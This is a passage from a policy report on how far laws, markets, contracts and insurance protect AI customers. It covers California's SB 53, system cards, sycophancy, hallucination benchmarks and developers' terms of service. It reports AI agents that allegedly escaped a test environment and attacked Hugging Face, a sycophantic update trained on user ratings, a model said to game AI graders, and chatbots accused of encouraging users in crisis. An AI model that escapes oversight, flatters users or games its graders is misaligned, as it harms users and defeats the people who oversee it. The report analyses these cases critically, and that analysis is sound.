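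Both studies date from December 2025, so they provide a baseline for SB 53 but can't show whether it has improved anything. Outsiders have less material to score in Europe because developers send their full reports to the AI Office.

It may be unfair to judge SB 53 by what customers learn from it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer, presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for policymakers. The group expects government bodies to check what companies disclose, and thinks California still has to strengthen these checks.

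Critics doubt that there is much checking. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly says that the law obtains "disclosure of intent". ARI's prediction has been largely right so far, since the first public allegation of a violation came from a watchdog group within six weeks.

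### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that law, SB 53. The group pointed out that the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do, and OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

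OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company conceded that its framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

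The evidence was thin even on OpenAI's reading of the rule. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That doesn't prove GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it in the same document that announced the test results, and judged that it had complied. It could have openly amended its framework instead, as SB 53 allows.

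The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Since only that office can enforce SB 53, customers don't know whether California accepts OpenAI's interpretation. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

The law did accomplish something here. The Midas Project could compare the model's release with OpenAI's promises only because OpenAI had published a framework and a system card, and the company felt obliged to explain itself in public. In Bovens's terms, there was information, questioning and some debate. But nobody passed judgment, and the programmers paying for GPT-5.3-Codex had no way to ask anyone to do so.

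### When California did sue

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an alleged attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment in July and attacked the platform over about two and a half days. OpenAI said it found out only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

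SB 53 was little help. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state didn't consider the attack serious enough to meet the law's reporting threshold, probably because SB 53 counts a loss of control as reportable only if someone dies or is injured. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

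Bonta instead cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute on the complaint's first page. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so he could still invoke SB 53. But his central accusation does not depend on a testing law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it tested models in secure environments with close monitoring, and that it broke its own internal policies. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

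The suit also shows how hard it can be to get answers from a developer. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even a state with the power to compel answers had trouble getting them, and a customer using the contact address that SB 53 requires is unlikely to do better.

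The attack took place during testing, before there was a product to release, and customers have particularly little information about this stage. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to send the state summaries every quarter. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers must disclose about these models or make public. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public general summaries and keeping sensitive details for regulators and trusted outsiders. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a full description of the safeguards would also help anyone trying to defeat them.

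Other officials have also used general laws. A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after the attack, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* cites possible violations of consumer protection and privacy statutes. In January 2026, within days of opening an investigation, Bonta had ordered xAI to stop the creation of sexual images of people without their consent, as he announced in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). SB 53 was already in force, but it doesn't cover such images, which harm one person at a time.

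### What a system card covers

Most customer complaints are of this smaller kind. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) covers a Californian who relied on ChatGPT for confidentiality agreements that were allegedly defective. In the suit by Michael Lines, Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him on the day he attempted suicide. The woman who sued over her former boyfriend's harassment says that ChatGPT vouched for his sanity when people close to him wanted him to see a mental health professional. Florida also sued over harm to users in June 2026, under consumer protection law (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026).

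Lawsuits can't show how common such harms are, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave a rough idea of how many people were at risk. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was over a million people a week. Most of them were presumably in distress before they opened ChatGPT, but its replies to them matter a great deal.

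OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 is a favourable example of how much these customers could have learned from such a document, because it covers far more ordinary behaviour than SB 53 now requires. OpenAI has since replaced the model. The card reports results for a fast version, which answers at once, and a slower version, which reasons first.

| **Harm** | **What OpenAI reported for GPT-5** | **What a customer could learn** |
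|---|---|---|
| **False answers** | 11.6% of the fast version's replies contained a major factual error, against 20.6% for GPT-4o | About one reply in nine may be seriously wrong; no separate figure for legal or business questions |
| **Bad medical advice** | The fast version scored 25.5% and the reasoning version 46.2% on a set of difficult health conversations, marked against doctors' criteria | The reasoning version is the better choice for health questions; no estimate of how often advice would injure someone |
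| **Encouraged delusions** | A score for excessive agreement fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 | GPT-5 flatters less; no result for users who are losing touch with reality |
| **Self-harm** | Scores for avoiding prohibited replies | The model usually refuses to give instructions; little about how it treats a person over weeks of conversation |
| **Emotional dependence** | No result; OpenAI said it was still researching how to measure it | Nothing yet |

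A consumer who saw the first two rows would have good reason to check important answers and to choose the reasoning version for a medical question. But few consumers read system cards, and many people got ChatGPT's fast version by default.

A deployer can do more with the card, because it can compare models and has staff to interpret the scores. But a company building a health app would still have to run its own tests, because its users may ask simpler questions than those in OpenAI's difficult set, or leave out symptoms that the test conversations mention. Replies lose points for omitting something helpful as well as for being wrong, so a score of 46.2% doesn't mean that 53.8% of them were dangerous.

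Customers learned more two months later, when OpenAI updated GPT-5. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the version people had been using since August. These were deliberately hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use would have been lower. OpenAI published the older version's 77% score only when it had a better version to announce.

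SB 53 doesn't require any of the results in the table, so OpenAI could leave them out of its next system card. Other developers disclose less. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers use system cards unevenly and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

### The update that passed its tests

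A developer can also run many tests but leave out an important one. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is its unusually frank account of its mistakes. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of the truth or their interests. The updated GPT-4o flattered people, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

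The problem came from the training. Developers train a model partly by having it produce replies and rewarding the better ones, which makes similar replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

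OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before release. The results of its automated tests of the model's behaviour and abilities generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. Those with the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

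Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spent time talking to the model before the release, did report that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and didn't identify sycophancy as such. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. Over the weekend people posted examples online, including replies that praised absurd business ideas and a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged on Sunday that the model had become too sycophantic. That night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

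Customers thus did in three days what the company's tests had failed to do, by complaining publicly and in large numbers about something anyone could recognise from a screenshot. But customers had also helped cause the problem. Their ratings trained the model to flatter, and those who tried the update early gave OpenAI a reason to release it. People apparently liked flattery in a single reply but disliked it once they saw what it did to other people's conversations. The complaints also covered only the most obvious cases. In his lawsuit, Winters describes a model that was still reassuring him too readily that summer, months after the withdrawal.

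A legal duty to test under a law like SB 53 probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic update, because flattery isn't among the catastrophic risks it covers. A broader duty to pass behavioural tests might not have stopped it either, since the update did well on OpenAI's existing tests. Lawmakers would have had to think of testing for sycophancy before OpenAI made it a condition of release. A duty to publish the testers' doubts would have had a better chance, because users and journalists would have known what to look for on the first day.

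OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good, and to give its testers' impressions more weight. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. All of these changes are voluntary, and customers can check that OpenAI is keeping to them only through the test results it chooses to publish.

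### Why lawmakers start with catastrophes

Leaving everyday harms out of a testing law is more defensible than it may sound to someone in Winters's position. Customers can find out for themselves that a chatbot flatters them or invents court cases, and then complain or leave, but they can't find out whether it would help a stranger build a biological weapon. Even if they could, most of the victims would be third parties, so customers would have little reason to pay more for a safer model. Stelling and colleagues also point out that older industries improved their safety gradually after accidents, which isn't acceptable if the first accident could be irreversible or global.

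This is a convincing reason to require tests for catastrophic risks, but a weaker reason to require only those tests, because customers like Winters often can't recognise everyday harms either. People whose delusions a chatbot encourages may rate it highly, and the users who exposed the sycophantic update were mostly people it hadn't fooled.

A wider mandate could require developers to publish test results without setting pass marks. Developers like OpenAI already measure false answers and responses to users in crisis, so publishing those results, with absolute failure rates and for every major update, would take little extra work. Customers could then at least compare one version with the next. The practical objections to a wider mandate apply mainly to pass marks. Everyday harms are too varied for lawmakers to list in full, and developers might tune their models to whichever tests the law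 required. A long list could also take up the time of testers who should be working on weapons and cyberattacks.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Some states have started to regulate one kind of everyday harm through separate laws on *companion chatbots*, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support. California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as SB 53. Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and they must refer users at risk to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break.

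Unlike SB 53, SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for an injunction and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, but leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

Neither law requires a test before release. The California legislature came closer with a second bill, AB 1064. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the pending bill, quotes the legislators' view that giving children unsafe companion chatbots was "a reckless social experiment". The bill would have barred operators from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things, so an operator would have needed evidence about its product's behaviour before children could use it. Newsom vetoed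 the bill in October 2025 because he thought it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can promise that a general chatbot will never say something harmful. A limit on the failure rate would have avoided this problem.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. This definition could include ChatGPT, although OpenAI might argue that it sells a general assistant. The law's main safeguards address suicide and self-harm, so they wouldn't have applied to questions about dizzy spells. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The state will learn how often the safeguard worked, but not how often a chatbot failed to recognise a user in danger.

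## Can customers make developers safer by choosing between products?

Customers can push developers to fix faults they notice and are hurt by. They have much less influence over dangers they can't see or that fall on other people, and they sometimes prefer the less cautious product. Mandatory public grades could help with the hidden dangers, although the best-known evidence for such grades, from Los Angeles restaurants, is weaker than many people think.

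The argument for relying on the market is that if one model is safer than its rivals at the same price, customers will choose it and its developer will earn more. Developers therefore have a reason to test their models, fix the problems they find and advertise the results. Customers can also decide how much safety is worth paying for, which is an advantage because a novelist and a hospital need different things from a model.

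Developers do advertise safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its flagship model, called it the most intelligent and best aligned model in the world. *Aligned* means roughly that a model does what people intend it to do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the page for the next version, opens with professional work, coding and lower costs, and covers safety and alignment only near the end. Companies presumably start with what sells, so this order is weak evidence that safety sells less well than those features.

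Customers can make developers safer by choosing between products only if they can recognise a safer product before they choose it and would bear the harm themselves. Suppose a safeguard costs each customer $5 a year, saves that customer $2 in expected harm and saves other people $20. It is well worth having, but customers who think only of themselves won't pay $5 to save $2. Generous customers might pay, but anyone planning an attack would choose a model without the safeguard.

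### Used cars and silent developers

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain what happens when buyers can't judge quality.

In an imaginary market, owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, with equal numbers at every value, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. Every car ought to find a buyer. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they will pay only what an average one is worth to them. At a price of $2,000, all the owners would sell, but the average car would be worth only $1,500 to a buyer, so nobody would buy. If the price drops to $1,500, the owners of the best quarter of the cars keep them, and the average car still on sale is worth only $1,125 to a buyer. With each price cut, the owners of the best remaining cars drop out, and the average car left is still worth only three-quarters of the asking price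 to a buyer, so in the end nobody trades.

AI models sell well because customers can see much of what a model does. Akerlof's problem applies to the qualities they can't see. Unlike the owner of a used car, a developer also chooses how good to make its product. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, their study of Los Angeles restaurants, Jin and Leslie point out that a restaurant has little incentive to invest in hygiene if diners can't recognise it, though reputation and official minimum standards help. Similarly, a developer that delays a model for extra testing gives up sales, and customers may not notice any difference.

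Other economists, notably Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, argued that good firms would solve this problem by disclosing their quality. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which only they know. If all of them stay silent, customers assume each has the average score of 3, so the developers with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing. Customers then assume that the silent ones average 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. The developer with a 2 follows, because customers would otherwise assume its score is 1.5. Only the worst developer stays silent, and customers can infer its score from that. Economists call this process *unraveling*, and if it worked, no law would have to require disclosure.

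Unraveling depends on customers being suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people are, using a game in which one player knows a secret number and can reveal it or say nothing. The other player guesses the number, and the player who knows it does better when the guess is high. Those players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The players who knew the number predicted the guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended on those predictions.

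AI customers rarely get that kind of feedback. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a symptom may never find out that it was wrong, let alone connect it with a test result the developer left out. OpenAI behaved like the players in the game when it published GPT-5's weaker result on suicide and self-harm only alongside a better one.

Customers can also misread silence. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of restaurants that could choose whether to post their hygiene grades, found that the better A-grade restaurants often didn't post theirs, while weaker As and stronger Bs did so to stand out. A customer who assumed the worst of every restaurant without a posted grade would have avoided some of the cleanest kitchens. Disclosure by some AI developers hasn't pushed all the others to disclose either. IBM scored high on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but xAI and Midjourney didn't match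 it.

A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose information. For AI, policymakers could require every developer to publish results for the same list of tests and to write "not tested" for any test it hadn't run.

### What customers can compare

Private testers already let customers compare models on some qualities. The firm Artificial Analysis, for example, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate".

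The differences are large. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 4%, as did its Gemini 4 Carbon on a medium setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. For every 100 questions each model failed to answer correctly, Argon would have given a false answer to about 4 and Astra to 59. This difference matters a great deal to someone who asks about a contract or a medicine and can't check the reply.

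Astra's 59% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows the difference. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%. These figures imply a hallucination rate of well over half, yet Fable 5.2 had the best net score of any model. A tiny model called LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 8%. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%, so customers need to see both the hallucination rate and the net score.

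Even a customer who understood the numbers might not have been able to act on them. In late October Google was offering both of its low-guessing models only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The overall ranking from Artificial Analysis (2026) is also little help in comparing how much models guess, because guessing has a weight of 5% and most of the rest goes to coding, science and professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in that ranking despite its 59% guessing rate.

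Google seems to have worked on making its models guess less. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that this model's guessing rate was 38 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. Google reduced the rate again with Gemini 4 and got good publicity for it when Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, put the low rate in the headline. Google may have wanted more reliable models anyway, so these reductions don't prove that the ranking changed its behaviour. OpenAI faced the same public ranking and still released a model that guesses more often than not.

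Another advantage of independent figures is that the developer can't revise them. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published results after launch and kept changing others. Companies should correct mistakes, but customers who compared models on launch day would have been using the wrong numbers.

A test made of separate factual questions wouldn't have warned Winters, whose problem developed over months of conversation. Customers can compare models on guessing because a private firm chose to measure it. If nobody measures a fault, customers have only their own experience and other people's stories to go on.

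### Do customers leave over safety?

The best-known attempt by customers to punish an AI developer by leaving was the boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026. Campaigners first objected to a donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made to a group supporting President Trump. The boycott grew after OpenAI made an agreement with the Department of War, just after Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's Claude then became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

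The boycott shows that many people can switch within days when they have a good alternative. It also suggests that some customers care about harm to others, since few of them could have expected autonomous weapons to be used against them. But they were reacting to a decision that could be explained in a headline, and some just disliked OpenAI's politics, so the boycott isn't evidence that customers compare models' test results.

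Customers also complain about models that are frustrating to work with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, surveyed reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and found them mostly negative. Mowshowitz thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wanted, and tends to take on more than they asked for. Sam Altman had already acknowledged at the release that OpenAI needed to do more to make its models nice to work with, and promised to prioritise it. The market works at its best here because the people who suffer from the fault notice it within hours and are paying customers whom OpenAI wants to keep.

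Deployers probably have more influence than consumers, because they could lose their own customers if a model misbehaves. But companies seldom announce why they changed suppliers, so there is little public evidence of them leaving a developer over safety.

### When customers want less caution

Customers sometimes push developers to be less safe. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users protested that it brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days. GPT-4o was the more sycophantic of the two, and Winters and others blame it in their lawsuits. Users protested again when the company retired it in February 2026.

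Customers had understandable reasons to object when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August. They had no warning, some had built their work around the model, and others found the new one cold. For many of them, warmth was the main reason to use the product. Still, OpenAI restored a model with a known fault because customers wanted it. Publishing a worse safety score for GPT-4o might have changed some minds, but probably not those of people who had become attached to it.

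In September 2026 four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued the products' developers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent other paying subscribers across the United States. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to the suit, the companies coordinated largely on September 12. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that day calling for the industry to slow down in favour of stronger safety measures, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

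The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if profit-making companies controlled safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs don't oppose companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law, so the suit isn't simply a demand for less safety. Amodei had suggested that the government grant a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman thought that companies could start the work without one. The suit has only four plaintiffs, so it can't show what most subscribers want.

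But the claim does rest on the idea that customers lose when models improve more slowly, and many customers would surely agree. A cautious developer may therefore lose customers to a faster rival if it slows down alone, or be sued by them if it slows down together with its rivals. A law that required the same tests of every developer would avoid both problems, because no developer would fall behind by testing or need to make a deal with the others.

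### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

A law could also help customers choose by requiring a simple public grade. Los Angeles County tried this with restaurants. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card with the grade from their hygiene inspection. The rule took effect in January 1998, though cities within the county could decide whether to adopt it. Inspectors had been visiting these restaurants for years, so the cards mainly changed what diners knew. A law might similarly require AI developers to publish tests they already run.

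Jin and Leslie (2003) studied restaurant hygiene grade cards using inspection records, sales tax data and hospital admissions. The average inspection score rose from about 75% to 90% between 1996 and 1998, and they attributed an increase of about 5% to the cards. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B.

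Scores could have risen because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors graded more leniently to avoid hurting businesses. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found that the cards had reduced them by 20%. They concluded that restaurants had become cleaner. Restaurants that could choose whether to post their cards improved almost as much as those that had to, perhaps because they expected posting to become mandatory for them soon.

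The result became famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the illness figure came up in 61% of the policy debates it identified. The paper's analysis suggests that the figure was wrong.

Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that Southern California had suffered one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks shortly before the cards arrived. Illness was already falling as the outbreak faded. Between 1995–97 and 1998–99, admissions for foodborne illness fell by roughly 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its restaurant grading. When Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to those other counties, it showed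 a false effect of grade cards. Comparing Los Angeles with its neighbours and correcting a flaw in the statistical model reduced the estimated effect to about zero.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. Admissions in Los Angeles fell sharply relative to central and Northern California, but Jin and Leslie agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. Restaurants in the neighbouring counties might have cleaned up too, for example because chains use the same procedures everywhere, and that would hide a real effect. Ho and colleagues looked for such a spillover and found nothing significant. The end of an outbreak across the whole region seems the better explanation for the fall in admissions.

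They didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. But the hospital data had been Jin and Leslie's evidence that the higher scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors. Without it, the cards still seem to have changed where people ate and what scores restaurants got, but nobody knows whether they prevented any illness. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, gives another reason for doubt, because it found that New York's inspectors differed so much that the city's grades were unreliable.

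### What an AI safety grade would need

Grades are better suited to harms that customers suffer themselves, such as false answers, bad medical advice and poor responses in a crisis, than to catastrophic risks. Diners can use a restaurant's hygiene grade to avoid getting sick, but a grade for how well a model resists helping with a biological weapon would mainly help attackers choose which model to try first. For catastrophic risks, it makes more sense to require every model to meet a minimum standard.

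One overall grade would hide too much, just as the Artificial Analysis ranking hides guessing. Customers would need separate grades for uses such as health, law and emotional support. Each grade should show how often the model fails in realistic conversations, including long ones. It should also count needless refusals, as China's test does.

Testers would have to keep many of the questions secret and replace them regularly. Tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the weight in the latest Artificial Analysis ranking. On its guessing test, 86 models had nearly the same net scores on public and private questions, so developers don't seem to have gamed that one. They would have a stronger motive to game a legal grade. Gaming is also a risk because many tests now rely on AI graders, and Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader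 rewards.

The grade would also have to stay current as the product changes. Los Angeles inspectors visited each restaurant about twice a year. Developers can change a chatbot far more often than that, so a grade would have to apply to a particular version, and a significant update would require a new test.

People are more likely to use a grade if they see it while they are choosing. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that got an alert were less likely to get another. A chatbot could show its health grade when someone asks about a symptom. Companies that build a model into their own apps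 would have to show its grade too, since their users may not know which model they are talking to.

The hardest part would be finding out whether the grades made anyone safer. Ho and colleagues planned an experiment with restaurant grades in and around Seattle, and realised that hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much by chance that even a 20% drop would be hard to detect. Injuries from chatbot advice would be even harder to count, because doctors have no routine way of recording them. Ho recommended publishing detailed inspection data so that outsiders could check how well restaurant grading worked, and a law on AI grades could require detailed test results to be published too. Regulators could also first show the grades to a random half of users and compare how often each half acted on bad advice.

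## What protection do contracts and insurance give customers?

If customers can't make a developer safer by leaving, they can try to get its promises in writing. But developers write most of the contracts, and they offer business customers help with copyright claims but very little if a model gives dangerous advice or makes an expensive mistake. The law overrides some of these terms, mainly when someone is physically hurt. Insurers could make companies test more, but some have excluded AI from their policies instead.

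### What consumers agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) offer ChatGPT "as is" and at the user's "sole risk". OpenAI doesn't promise accurate answers, and users agree not to treat them as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or the fees the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. That comes to $240 for someone who has paid $20 a month for a year and $100 for someone who pays nothing, far less than the cost of treating blood clots in both lungs.

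Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cap its liability at only six months of fees, with the same $100 minimum. They also require individual users to cover Anthropic's losses from claims over their use of the product, which OpenAI and Google require only of businesses. Google (2026) sets a $200 minimum and doesn't limit its liability for wilful misconduct or *gross negligence*, meaning extreme carelessness.

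Anthropic and Google send disputes to the courts. OpenAI requires arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account. Users can't bring class actions, but similar claims by 25 or more people with the same lawyers are arbitrated in batches of up to 50. An arbitrator can question OpenAI and order it to pay, so arbitration is a forum in Bovens's sense, but other customers may never hear about the case. Someone who wants an order protecting other users, as Winters does, would have to finish arbitrating their own claim before asking a court for one. Courts in San Francisco decide whether the arbitration clause is enforceable.

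The terms give users little say over changes to a product. Anthropic can change or withdraw its services without notice, though it promises to try to give notice. OpenAI promises notice and a refund of unused prepayments if it discontinues a service. But ChatGPT continued when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, so this promise may not help someone who relies on a particular model.

All three companies also restrict what people may do with their models. Some of these rules, such as the bans on bypassing safeguards, plainly protect other people, but some mostly protect the developer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services aren't intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Yet OpenAI tests its models on health conversations, publishes the scores and sells a version of ChatGPT to healthcare organisations. The terms also make users responsible for whatever OpenAI's agents do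 on their behalf, including purchases.

### What businesses agree to

Businesses sign different contracts, but the limits are similar. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. The cap applies even to claims for negligence or a defective product. OpenAI's standard business agreement of May 2025, replaced in January 2026, had the same cap but lifted it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Google's cloud business also has a cap based on 12 months' fees, according to *Liability Cap*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service. By the site's broad classification, 284 of the 352 platforms it follows have a clause of this type, so AI developers are not unusual.

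Developers are more generous with *indemnities*, which are promises to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. If a publisher sues a business because Claude's output infringed its copyright, Anthropic will defend the business and pay the judgment, subject to some exceptions. This indemnity doesn't apply if a patient sues the business because Claude recommended a dangerous dose. OpenAI's indemnity for model output is also limited to intellectual property claims, and it lapses if the customer ignored relevant safety features. Google Cloud describes similar terms for its two AI indemnities, one for training data and one for output.

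| | **OpenAI** | **Anthropic** | **Google** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most a consumer can recover under the terms** | 12 months' fees or $100 | Six months' fees or $100 | 12 months' fees or $200 |
| **Where a consumer's dispute goes** | Arbitration, unless the user opts out | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County |
| **Notice before a service ends** | Yes | Not guaranteed | Yes, except in urgent cases |
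| **Most a business can recover under the terms** | 12 months' fees (May 2025 version) | 12 months' fees | Based on 12 months' fees |
| **What the AI indemnity for businesses covers** | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

The copyright indemnities show that customers can win protection without a law. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists seven companies that were offering them by the end of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. Businesses were worried about copyright suits, so developers had to reassure them to make sales. Customers seem to have pressed less hard for protection against unsafe behaviour, or developers have been less willing to offer it.

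Developers have a reasonable argument for treating copyright claims and wrong answers differently. They choose the training data, so they are well placed to bear the copyright risk. The harm from a wrong answer depends much more on how the customer uses it, for example in a film script or in a hospital. Anthropic accordingly makes business customers responsible for checking whether outputs suit their purpose, and requires them to warn their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. This makes sense for mistakes a customer can catch, but less sense for a fault in the model itself, which may affect every customer and which only the developer can fix.

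### A $3 million mistake

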